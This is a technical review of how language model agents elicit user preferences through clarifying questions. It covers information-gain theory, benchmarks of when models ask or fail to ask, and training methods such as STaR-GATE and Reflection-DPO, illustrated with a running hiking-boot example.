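# Preference elicitation by language model agents, from internal knowledge and from external environments

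## How a language model explores what a person wants

Preference elicitation is the process of finding out what a person wants by asking questions or showing options and learning from the replies. Recommendation software has always needed it. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, counted it among the more important problems in AI, with uses ranging from product websites to clinical decisions. It was hard then and still is, because people differ widely in what they value and find it difficult to put their own preferences into numbers. With large language models, an assistant can now ask people what they want in ordinary language, on almost any subject. Shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's Shopping Research already do this.

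A user asks an assistant for hiking boots and gives a size, a price limit and a colour. The assistant can ask only three or four questions before it recommends a pair. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses the same shopper to show how much such a request leaves out. A beginner may not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs (the rubber studs on the sole) affects which terrain is safe to walk on.

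A latent preference is one that the user has not stated and the model must infer. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) compare finding one to playing 20 Questions, with the preference as the hidden object. In one of their test conversations, a traveller wants restaurants in Mumbai but does not mention avoiding spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, followed up on the traveller's first answer by asking about the regions of India, the dishes of Maharashtra and the festival calendar, and did not ask about diet until its fifth question. With a limit of four questions, it would not have discovered that the traveller avoids spicy food.

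The assistant in the boots example also has no record of this user. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) calls this a cold start, the point where the agent has observed none of the user's choices. The agent's estimates about the user then come entirely from its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it sees an answer. A returning customer can also present something close to a cold start, since a long history of buying novels gives the agent little information about which boots that person would like.

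The limit on questions should depend partly on users' patience. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, had participants find an assigned Amazon product by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". They answered an average of 11.4 questions per product when the system silently corrected their mistakes, and 21 when it used their answers as given. Ordinary shoppers would probably give up sooner, because the participants were paid and knew which product they were looking for.

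The first few questions seem to bring most of the benefit. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) capped eight language models at one to three questions per task in four customer-service domains, and the models kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned without a cap. The cap was not drastic, since the models asked only 2.84 questions per session without it. But asking few questions does not ensure a good result. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) allowed 21 models up to five questions before they answered a problem in a style suited to the user. The models asked 1.42 on average, and 29% of the attempts to personalise fitted the user worse than a generic answer did.

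### Elicitation as a decision process

Boutilier's paper supplied the formal picture that most later work uses, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the true state of the world, and that must infer the state from clues. For elicitation the parts are these:

- The hidden state is the user's preferences, written θ. They stay fixed during the conversation.
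- The actions are the questions the agent can ask, together with the final recommendation, which ends the process.
- The observations are the user's answers, which may be wrong.
- The belief is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. After the answer y to a question x, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid y, x) \propto p(y \mid \theta, x)\, p(\theta)$$

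In words, each candidate set of preferences gains or loses probability according to how well it would have predicted the answer.

Boutilier assigned a penalty to every question and let the conversation run until the benefit of another question no longer outweighed its penalty. Recent work often fixes the number of questions instead. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), the assistant has exactly T questions and must then act on what it has learned. Each question still involves a trade-off under a fixed limit, because asking it means giving up another.

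Exploration means choosing an action for the information it will provide. An assistant selling boots explores when it asks the user a question, which makes no sale itself but helps the assistant learn what the user wants. Recommending its current favourite straight away would be exploitation. One exchange of question and answer is a turn, and a whole conversation that ends in a recommendation is an episode. Researchers often score an episode by its regret, the value of the best available option minus the value of the one recommended. If the best boot on offer is worth 90 points out of 100 to this user and the assistant recommends one worth 70, the regret is 20.

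Nobody can directly observe those points in a real customer, which is one reason so many experiments use simulated users. A simulated user is a language model told to answer as a person with given preferences, and the written description of that person is a persona. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, for example, Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play the customers. They also had GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro score every product from 0 to 100 as each persona would, so regret can be calculated by subtracting one score from another.

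Simulated users are convenient, but they behave differently from real people, which can make evaluations of agents inaccurate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, giving more information up front and pushing back less when a conversation went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

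People also make mistakes when they answer. In the study by Zou and colleagues, 12–17% of answers contradicted the description of the product the participant was looking for. Yang and colleagues checked 327 answers from their simulated customers against the personas and found no genuine contradiction. Simulated users are therefore a reasonable way to rank methods, but a weaker guide to how well a method will work with actual shoppers.

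### What a question is worth

To choose among questions the agent needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is entropy:

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \log_2 p(\theta)$$

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities are enough to identify the right one.

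An answer is informative to the extent that it lowers this number. The agent has to choose its question before it hears the answer, however, so it averages over the answers it expects. That average is the expected information gain, as Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, lay out:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, H(\theta \mid y, x)$$

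The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to compute:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, H(y \mid \theta, x)$$

Here the first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the person's preferences perfectly. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game of guessing a celebrity. The answer to "European?" is uncertain at first (0.97 bits) but nearly certain once one knows who the celebrity is (0.17 bits), so the gain is 0.80 bits. Whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain at first (0.89 bits), but knowing who the celebrity is hardly reduces that uncertainty (0.88 bits), so the gain is 0.01 bits.

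Choudhury and colleagues tested whether a language model can choose informative questions without explicitly calculating their expected information gain. GPT-4o had to identify 100 hidden animals, with 20 questions for each. When prompted to ask informative questions, it found 45. Their method, BED-LLM, has the same model list candidate animals, removes those that conflict with earlier answers, and computes the expected information gain of each question the model proposes. GPT-4o found 93 animals with this method. It found 70 when it chose the questions itself from the filtered candidates, and 25 when the method kept the calculation but did not filter the candidates. GPT-4o evidently knew enough about animals to win nearly every game, but lost because it didn't reliably track what the answers had ruled out. It is a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may differ for models of late 2026.

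Asking the question with the highest score at each turn is a greedy strategy, and it can fail. Boutilier showed this for a different score, the expected value of information, under which a question has value only if its answer could change the decision. In the example, six outcomes form a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones. Those two are worth about 0.95 each and the other four about 0.05. The agent can choose a seventh outcome, which is safe and worth about 0.75, or a coin toss between two neighbours on the ring. A single question about one outcome can raise the value of the best coin toss to about 0.73 at most, which is less than the safe choice. The greedy agent therefore gives every question a value of zero, asks none, and settles for 0.75, although a short series of questions would identify a coin toss worth 0.95.

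Expected information gain does not stall in this case, since the same single question yields about 0.92 bits. Its weakness is that a question scores just as highly for distinguishing between two boots that the user would like equally well.

### Eight boots

Suppose eight boots match the user's size, price and colour, and each is equally likely to be the right one, so the entropy is 3 bits. The assistant has not looked at the catalogue, but it assumes from general knowledge that half of the boots are waterproof. On that assumption, either answer to "Do you need them waterproof?" leaves four boots, or 2 bits of entropy. The expected information gain is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can provide.

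All eight boots in the actual catalogue are waterproof, so all eight remain whatever the user replies. The assistant has used one of its few questions and gained 3 − 3 = 0 bits.

Three of the eight are wide. A user who wants a wide boot (probability 3/8) leaves three candidates, or 1.58 bits, and a user who does not (probability 5/8) leaves five, or 2.32 bits. The expected gain is

$$3 - \left(\tfrac{3}{8} \times 1.58 + \tfrac{5}{8} \times 2.32\right) \approx 0.95 \text{ bits}$$

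The waterproof question was reasonable, since hikers do care about wet feet, but the assistant was wrong about what was on the shelf. Its understanding of hikers came from internal knowledge, which is what a language model has learned in training and stored in its weights, available without looking anything up. The shelf is part of the external environment, a source outside the model that it can inspect or act in. A model can draw on internal knowledge for the features that matter to people, but only the environment can supply the features that distinguish the available options.

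The catalogue alone is not enough either. It may record each boot's warehouse bay, and the bays may split the eight boots into two groups of four. But no shopper can answer a question about bays, so its gain is zero, for the same reason as with thrash metal. Designers of product search have run into this problem. Entropy is the classical criterion for choosing a product question, and *Automatic Construction of Persian E-Commerce Dialogue Datasets for Conversational Product Search* (2026) extends it with the coverage and answerability of the features in a real catalogue.

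Unreliable answers reduce the gain from even a good question. If the user misreports the need for a wide boot 15% of the time, which is within the range Zou and colleagues measured, the width question's gain falls from 0.95 bits to about 0.37 under the second form of the formula.

*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (Jarboui and Memari, 2025) describes a mistake similar to the waterproof one in a live shopping assistant. The assistant, at the company Gorgias, handles about 200,000 shopper messages a day for thousands of brands. In its first version, a language model judged whether a request was vague, in which case the assistant should ask a question, or precise, in which case it should recommend a product. This failed on requests such as "nails", which is broad in a nail-supply shop with hundreds of matching products but narrow in a general beauty shop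 with a handful. The model had no access to the catalogue, so it could not tell which case applied. Pasting thousands of products into its prompt made it more likely to invent things.

The replacement runs a search, takes the 50 closest products, turns their relevance scores into probabilities and computes the entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The system asks a question if the entropy is high and recommends products if it is low. Jarboui and Memari checked the measure against ordinary searches in the shops. The product the shopper then opened was among the first ten results about 60% of the time when the entropy was below 0.3, and about 20% of the time when it was above 0.8. Entropy over the real catalogue is therefore a fair measure of how vague a request is. It is less clear whether acting on it increases sales. In a trial with real customers, conversations grew longer, but the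 rise in purchases was not statistically significant.

### What there is to explore outside the model

The user is also outside the model, and some of what the agent needs can come only from the user. Zhang and colleagues call a question avoidable when the user has already answered it or when the agent could look up the answer, such as a price printed on the product page. By getting facts from the environment where it can, the agent saves its questions for things only the user knows. The facts available depend on the kind of environment, which in the literature can be the items, the population of other users, or the agent's own past episodes.

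The items determine what the model can recommend and how a question divides them, as in the boots example. The model can also show items during the conversation, because some preferences form only while the user is looking at products.

Records of other users change the assistant's prior. Suppose half of the earlier buyers with the same size and budget chose one particular boot, and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven. The entropy is then about 2.4 bits before the assistant asks anything, compared with 3 bits if it had only the catalogue. Such records also show which preferences go together, which a product catalogue does not. In an example from Bose and colleagues, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one preference is evidence about the other.

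Past episodes are the information an agent has gathered from its own earlier interactions. Yang and colleagues describe a sales agent that serves a stream of unknown customers. After enough of them, it might notice that most fall into a few groups and that it can reliably tell the groups apart with two or three questions. In a niche market with idiosyncratic buyers, it should learn that the same broad questions are useless. Unlike a ready-made dataset, this source depends on the agent's own choices. An assistant that never asked its last fifty customers about width has no answers about width to learn from. A question that is barely worth asking to help the present customer may therefore still be worth asking because the answer could help with later ones.

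Most systems mix these sources with internal knowledge, though a model that writes its own free-form questions relies on its weights alone. Handa and colleagues use a language model to name the features that matter in a domain, and a separate statistical learner to track how much the user cares about each. The mix often depends on which sources are available. A new shop has a catalogue but no earlier buyers or past conversations, so for its first customers the assistant has to rely on the model's knowledge of what people want from a boot.

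## GATE: questions drawn from the model's own knowledge

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model relies almost entirely on the knowledge in its weights. It reads a short description of the domain, writes a question, reads the user's answer and writes the next question. It has no catalogue, no records of other users and no past conversations. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns more about a person by asking such questions than from the person's own written instructions or judgments of real examples. They first posted the work in 2023 and used that year's GPT-4, so the scores are dated, but the comparison between methods is still useful, partly because the participants were real people.

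### An objective and a grid

Li and colleagues treat a person's preferences as a function f, which gives that person's answer to any input, for example whether this reader would open this article. An elicitation policy interacts with the person and produces a specification s. This can be a written paragraph, a set of labelled examples or the transcript of a conversation. A predictor f̂(s) then uses the specification to guess the person's answers to new inputs. A good policy minimises

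$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A\big(f, \hat{f}(s)\big)\right]$$

averaged over people and conversations. C(s) is the user's effort, such as the number of words typed. A is the distance between the user's answers and the predicted ones, so a lower value means better alignment. The weights α and β determine how much extra effort a gain in accuracy is worth, much as the penalty on each question does in Boutilier's model. No GATE method actually computes this objective. The experiment instead gives every method the same five minutes and compares the accuracy of the predictions.

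Methods for producing a specification can be interactive or passive, and either kind can take labels on examples or free-form text from the user. An interactive method can change its next query in response to the user's answers, while a passive one collects all the user's input at once.

| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Supervised learning: the user labels a set of examples | Active learning: the system picks the next example to label from a fixed pool |
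| Free form | Prompting: the user writes a description | GATE: the model asks questions in ordinary language |

GPT-4 became a questioner through prompting alone, without the further training that later systems use. Li and colleagues wrote prompts for three policies:

- Generated examples: the model invents a case for the user to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine with a title and a short description.
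- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health and wellness.
- Open questions, such as what the user's hobbies are and why they appeal.

Each prompt contains the conversation so far and an instruction to write the most informative question possible about something the earlier questions have not covered. The model does not calculate expected information gain or keep an explicit record of its uncertainty. GPT-4o performed poorly with a similar bare instruction in Choudhury and colleagues' animal game.

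Some of the strategy also came from Li and colleagues. Their prompt for the news task tells the model that people's interests are broad and that it should prefer breadth to depth. They had tried letting users chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task.

GPT-4 also served as the predictor after the questions ended, again drawing on the knowledge in its weights. In an illustration of the method, a user mentions a subscription to *Scientific American*. That answer is useful only with prior knowledge of what the magazine publishes and what else its readers tend to like.

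### The study

Li and colleagues preregistered their experiments, which means that they fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance. The 388 participants each used one method in one domain for up to five minutes, and then judged a set of test cases:

- In the news task, 183 people said which of 16 online articles they would like to read.
- In the moral task, 121 people said whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 situations.
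- In the email task, 84 people said which of 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses.

GPT-4 read each participant's specification and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each test case. The score, p(correct), is the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues had first asked the model for plain yes-or-no predictions, but it sometimes gave the same answer for the whole test set.

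They then plotted the gain in p(correct) over the prediction made before any interaction, minute by minute, and measured the area under the curve. For the same final gain, the area is larger if a method learns quickly. Suppose two methods end with a gain of 0.10 after five minutes. If the first rises steadily to 0.10 in one minute and then stays level, its area is 0.05 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.45. If the second rises steadily over all five minutes, its area is ½ × 5 × 0.10 = 0.25.

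Open questions did significantly better on this measure than every baseline in the news and email tasks, but only matched written prompts in the moral task. With about 30 people per method, the study could easily have missed a modest difference there. The version that Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) first posted emphasizes yes-or-no questions more. These scored above written prompts in all three tasks, though the difference in the moral task was again not significant.

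The email result is weaker than it looks because the written prompts were easy to beat. They left GPT-4 slightly worse at predicting people's judgements than it was with no information. One participant, for example, wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Of the three GATE policies, only generated examples did significantly better than asking nothing in this task. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o as the predictor, open questions kept their lead in the news task but fell behind in the email task. GPT-4o seemed to interpret careless answers more literally than GPT-4 had.

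The GATE methods' advantage was also largely in speed. Their final p(correct) after five minutes was still generally higher, but the difference was often not significant. They learned quickly and then levelled off, which fits the pattern that the first few questions bring most of the benefit.

Participants rated the mental demand of their method from 1 to 7. They generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a prompt, and yes-or-no questions and labelling easier. The people who wrote prompts were overconfident. In the news task, their average rating of how well their prompt covered what mattered fell from 5.3 out of 7 to 3.9 after they saw the test articles. In the moral task, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

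The model's questions might also change the views they are meant to elicit. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the share of "yes" answers to each test case between people who had talked to the model and people who had only written a prompt. They found no difference. This rules out a large push in one direction, but a comparison between groups would miss individual changes that cancelled out.

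Mixtral, an open model, performed about as well as GPT-4 in the news task, both as questioner and as predictor. But it could get stuck on one topic, even though its prompt contained the same advice to prefer breadth. After one user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, it asked about articles on how running builds resilience for emergencies.

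### Invented questions against real articles

The news task is the only one in the study that compares questions from the model's own knowledge with material from outside the model. The model's open questions did better than two baselines that used outside material. Both baselines drew on the Microsoft News Dataset, a pool of about 160,000 real articles with descriptions. In the supervised baseline, 30 participants rated articles chosen at random. In the active-learning baseline, the system sorted the articles by meaning into 15 clusters and showed 31 participants one article from each cluster in turn until time ran out.

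GATE's comparison of open questions with articles from a pool changes both the source and the form of the question, so it doesn't establish that a model's knowledge is worth more than a catalogue. A yes or no about one article carries at most one bit, and the article may be on a subject that never comes up again. An open question lets a user say "science, but not finance" in a single reply. Comparing generated articles with real ones would be fairer, since the user judges both in the same way, but the clearest gains over the pool came from open questions.

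The pool method was also a fairly weak way to explore. It sampled for diversity by taking articles from each cluster in turn, so a reader who rejected three finance articles would still get a fourth when the finance cluster came round again. Active learning can explore better, for example by showing the article whose rating the model is least sure of. Li and colleagues compared diversity sampling with this strategy and with random selection, using simulated users, and found little difference between the three. But they measured uncertainty with an older GPT-3 model and cut the pool to a few hundred articles to save money, so the test is weak evidence about what a stronger system could do.

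The more basic limit is that neither questioner could see the 16 test articles. Suppose three of them were about tennis and none about finance. A questioner that could see the list would skip finance and ask whether the reader follows professional tournaments or wants to improve a serve. GPT-4 could not do this without the list, and the pool did not help because it supplied things to ask about, not the test articles. The study therefore does not test how well a questioner explores the items that the system will recommend.

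This set-up is quite realistic for a news service, which has to learn a reader's general taste because tomorrow's articles do not exist yet. A shop with eight boots in stock could instead base its questions on those boots. The result supports using the model's own questions to learn broad tastes quickly, but does not show how they would compare with questions based on the stock.

Later evidence is also more favorable to examples. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions, and two observed choices were enough to match the instructions. Prompts written by an AI that faced the same task did about as well as the choices, so the main problem was that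 people had difficulty describing what they wanted. This supports GATE's case against written prompts. It also suggests that a few well-matched examples can be very informative when the options differ in only a few ways, as lotteries do, unlike news articles. Ellis and Huang did not test an agent that asks questions.

### Finding preferences the user has not mentioned

GATE's participants knew that the conversation was meant to describe their preferences. In the 2025 benchmark by Tsaknakis and colleagues, the user instead makes an ordinary request and doesn't volunteer any preferences. GPT-4o plays both the user and the judge, and a second model is the assistant under test. After every turn the assistant drafts a full response, and the episode ends in success as soon as the judge finds that the draft satisfies all the hidden preferences. The four assistants tested were small by 2025 standards: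 GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The first task, the game of 20 Questions, shows how much success depends on a good starting point. GPT-4o-mini identified landmarks 93% of the time when told that the object was a landmark, and 13% of the time without that hint. Animals were the exception, at 93% with the hint and 97% without, probably because most models first asked whether the object was alive.

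In the second task, the assistant has up to ten turns to answer a practical question for a user with one to three hidden preferences. The success rates below are the lowest and highest among the four models.

| Topic | One hidden preference | Three hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Restaurants when travelling | 77–90% | 20–67% |
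| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

The third task is to summarise a text to suit a reader's preferences. With three preferences, success ranged from 44% to 93%.

Results were worst for shopping, which matters because most systems in this field are meant for shopping. The figures are rough, because each topic had only ten users and the judge followed its instructions in 74% of conversations, according to a check by three Claude models.

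An assistant can also score low despite asking good questions. In the second task, the most common errors were ignoring, contradicting or only partly applying a preference that the assistant had already uncovered. For the summaries, Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried a more active user, who could comment on each draft instead of answering the question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%. The models could evidently write a suitable summary when a user kept correcting them, but real users seldom make that much effort.

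### Newer models and the decision to ask

In both GATE and the 2025 benchmark, the researchers told the model to ask questions and decided when it should stop. Tests from 2026 more often leave these decisions to the model, and many models don't ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of such cases. Larger models were not clearly better. The models in *PrefDisco* also tended not to ask.

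*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) isolates the decision to ask from the rest of the task. Agents search a catalogue of 20,000 books for one that meets all of a simulated user's requirements. The request is the same in all three conditions, which differ only in what the user discloses. When the user stated every requirement at the start, four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 97.5% of the time on average. When the user stated one requirement and gave the others only if asked, average success fell to 75.6%, mainly because the agents did not ask. Adding one instruction to ask about unstated requirements brought every agent's success rate to at least 93.1%.

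That is a striking gain from a single sentence, but the task made asking easy, since one broad question was enough to get every requirement and asking carried no penalty. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which covers 130 underspecified tasks on a mobile phone, encouraging seven frontier agents to seek clarification made them ask too much. They had most trouble recognising which facts were available only from the user and not from the user's activity history. In *AcCoRD* (2026), which tested five models on shopping and travel tasks, prompting the models to reason about uncertainty before each step hardly changed their behaviour. They coped with preferences the user had left out, but did much worse with those that formed or changed during the conversation. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference less than 30% of the time.

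Models also tend to stop asking questions too early. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models problems with a known number of missing facts. In logic problems that lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Unlike preferences, these problems have definite answers, so the researchers could tell exactly when a model had enough information.

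A model's questions seem to be less of a weakness when it can see the options. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) showed six frontier models sets of 4 to 1,024 paragraphs and had them identify a target paragraph by asking yes-or-no questions, which a second copy of the model answered. The models had just enough questions to succeed if each one halved the set. For the best five models, each round went right about 92.8% of the time, which gives about a 47% chance (0.928¹⁰) of winning the ten-round game with 1,024 paragraphs. About half of the losses came from wrong answers, and most of the rest came from questions that failed to separate the target from another paragraph.

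A model that draws its questions from its weights may also overlook whole kinds of preference. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests how well models can interview a client to discover unstated requirements. The models found a moderate share of the requirements about interaction and content, but in almost every setting they found less than 1% of those about visual style. A model helping a shopper could easily fail to ask how they want a product to look.

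An agent can get around this by showing the user something, and the third condition in *τ-Rec-Books* requires it. In that condition, the user never states some of the requirements and only accepts or rejects the books the agent proposes. Each proposal works as a question, like the news articles in GATE's pool, except that the agent can recommend the books it proposes. The four models succeeded 28.3% of the time, and most of their failures came from recommending a book they had never proposed. A simple script that proposed the most popular matching books until the user accepted one solved 84 of 135 such tasks, and another that used each rejection to rule out possible requirements solved 129. When Narasimhan and Narasimhan told the models to propose a book before recommending it, the models did about as well as the first script and much worse than the second.

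## Training models to ask by hiding a user profile

A model prompted to ask questions, as in GATE, gets its strategy only from the prompt and its general training. Researchers could instead train a model to ask well, but they lack large collections of conversations with the good questions marked. Several groups work around this by giving a user profile to one part of the training system and hiding it from the model that asks the questions. The system can then measure how much of the hidden information each conversation brought out, and training makes the more successful questions more likely.

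### STaR-GATE

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, gave three roles to language models:

- The questioner, the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, receives an everyday request and asks the user up to three questions.
- The role-player, Mixtral-8x7B, has a persona and answers as that person.
- The oracle, GPT-4, reads the persona and the request and writes a response that suits this person. It takes no part in the conversation.

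Training then repeats four steps:

1. The questioner holds ten conversations with the role-player for each pairing of a request and a persona.
2. The system scores each conversation s by log p₀(g | t, s). This is the log-probability that the original, untrained questioner assigns to the oracle's response g after reading the request t and the conversation.
3. The system keeps the best of the ten conversations and fine-tunes the original questioner on it. This is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the behaviour wanted.
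4. The new questioner holds the next round of conversations, with different requests and personas.

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, and the oracle, which knows the user is vegetarian, writes one for mushroom lasagne. The untrained model initially gives this recipe a low probability. The probability rises after the user mentions being vegetarian, but hardly changes after a conversation about the size of the kitchen.

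After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final response to the untrained model's in 72% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. When other models played the user, the best win rates were 65% and 62%, so the questioner had partly adapted to the simulated user it was trained with.

The 72% win rate reflects both better questions and better use of the answers. When the untrained model wrote the final response from the trained model's conversations, the win rate reached only 57%, and fell back to 50% after the third round. The models in Tsaknakis and colleagues' benchmark also had trouble using what they had uncovered.

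Andukuri and colleagues also found that the choice of training responses mattered. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. A model trained on the oracle's responses began to invent facts about the user, because those responses contained details that the questions had not elicited. The version that worked was trained on the questioner's own responses to the best conversations.

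### Scoring a question by what it uncovered

This kind of score is closely related to expected information gain. Take the eight boots again, three of them wide, and suppose the training system knows which boot the simulated user wants. Before any question, that boot has a probability of 1/8. If it is a wide one, the question about width raises the probability to 1/3, a gain of log₂(1/3) − log₂(1/8) ≈ 1.42 bits. If it is not, the probability rises to 1/5, a gain of 0.68 bits. The average over many simulated users is

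$$\tfrac{3}{8} \times 1.42 + \tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.68 \approx 0.95 \text{ bits}$$

which is the expected information gain of the width question. Training on known profiles therefore favours roughly the same questions as an explicit calculation like BED-LLM's, but the finished model no longer has to calculate anything during the conversation. The average does depend on which users the researchers simulate.

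Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a gain of this kind as the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Their questioner, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, helps a customer-service agent when a request is unclear. The reward is zero for staying silent and can be negative for an unhelpful question, so the model also learns when not to ask. Training cut its questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the agent's success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%, close to the 18% the agent reached when it had the user's full instructions from the start.

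A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation gives little indication of which early question helped. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, add a reward at every turn for an improvement in the model's guess about the type of user it is talking to. If φ(b) measures how good the guess b is, the extra reward for a turn is

$$\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

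where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. An earlier theorem shows that a bonus of this form leaves the best strategy unchanged and can only affect how quickly the model finds it. The bonus helped the model learn more about simulated students and exercisers than training without it did.

### Rebuilding a profile one answer at a time

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) builds training examples in which a suitable next question is already known, rather than scoring questions. The method borrows its idea from diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise back into pictures. It deletes information from a user profile, much as diffusion training adds noise to a picture.

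The researchers, who work at Google, started from profiles of film viewers. A language model had written these from real users' ratings in MovieLens, a public dataset. One viewer's profile goes through the following steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 turns the profile into labelled entries, such as genres (action, adventure, fantasy, comedy), humour (silly, campy) and directors (Steven Spielberg, Michael Bay, Ron Howard). It ranks the labels from general to specific.
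2. Gemini writes questions that these entries answer.
3. The system takes the most specific question and deletes the entry that answers it, then does the same with the next question. This viewer's limited interest in animated musicals goes first, then the directors, then the humour. The genres go last and leave an empty profile.
4. Each deletion produces a training example, with the remaining profile as the input and the question about the deleted entry as the output. A profile that has just lost its directors, for instance, goes with a question about favourite directors.
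5. Gemma 7B, a smaller model, learns from these examples to write the next question for any partial profile.

In a real conversation, the trained model starts with an empty profile, asks a question, adds the question and its answer to the profile, and asks again. Because the deletions in training went from specific to general, the questions go from general to specific. Montazeralghaem and colleagues call these funnel questions. Their model tended to ask about genre and decade early, about directors, visual style and tone in the middle, and about special effects and atmosphere late. The models in *ReqElicitGym* almost always missed visual style. This model presumably asked about it because the profiles contained an entry for it.

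In the evaluation, the model started with no profile information and could ask up to ten questions to rebuild the profile. A simulated user answered from the full profile. The researchers compared the rebuilt profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

These are large gains, but word overlap favours a questioner that has learned the labels in the hidden profiles. The simulated user had also learned from data in the same format. Montazeralghaem and colleagues did not test whether the rebuilt profiles led to better film recommendations.

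A general question is also not always informative. If nearly every viewer in the data liked comedies, asking about comedy first would reveal little. The order came from Gemini's judgement of what is general, so the model learned a sensible interview plan, but nothing measured how much each question reduces uncertainty.

### A teacher that knows the preferences

The methods above separate the questions from the task that follows. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent has to make breakfast in a simulated kitchen and ask the user questions along the way. It has eight breakfast tasks and 16 personas. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, about 14 per persona on average, such as oat milk instead of dairy or cereal in the bowl before the milk. Five or six of these apply to a typical task.

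The training method Reflection-DPO uses the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as student and teacher. Only the teacher has the user's preferences in its prompt, and at each step it gives the action it would have taken. Suppose the student is about to serve plain cereal and the teacher would add almonds. If the student copied the teacher, it would learn to add almonds without any information about whether the user likes them.

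The reflection step is meant to prevent this. The student sees both actions and writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice, such as one about toppings. The system then calculates

$$\Delta_q = P(a^* \mid q, x) - P(a^* \mid x)$$

where a* is the teacher's action, q is the question and x is everything that has happened so far. If the question makes the teacher's action sufficiently more probable to the student, the student learns to ask it at that point. If the student already found the teacher's action plausible, it learns the action instead. When neither applies, the system discards the example. The last stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of options to favour one over the other. Here the pair is the chosen question or action and the student's original action.

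Patel and colleagues trained on 12 personas at a time and tested on those 12 and the other four. Satisfaction is the share of applicable preferences that the agent meets. If the agent leaves part of the breakfast unfinished, it fails every preference about that part.

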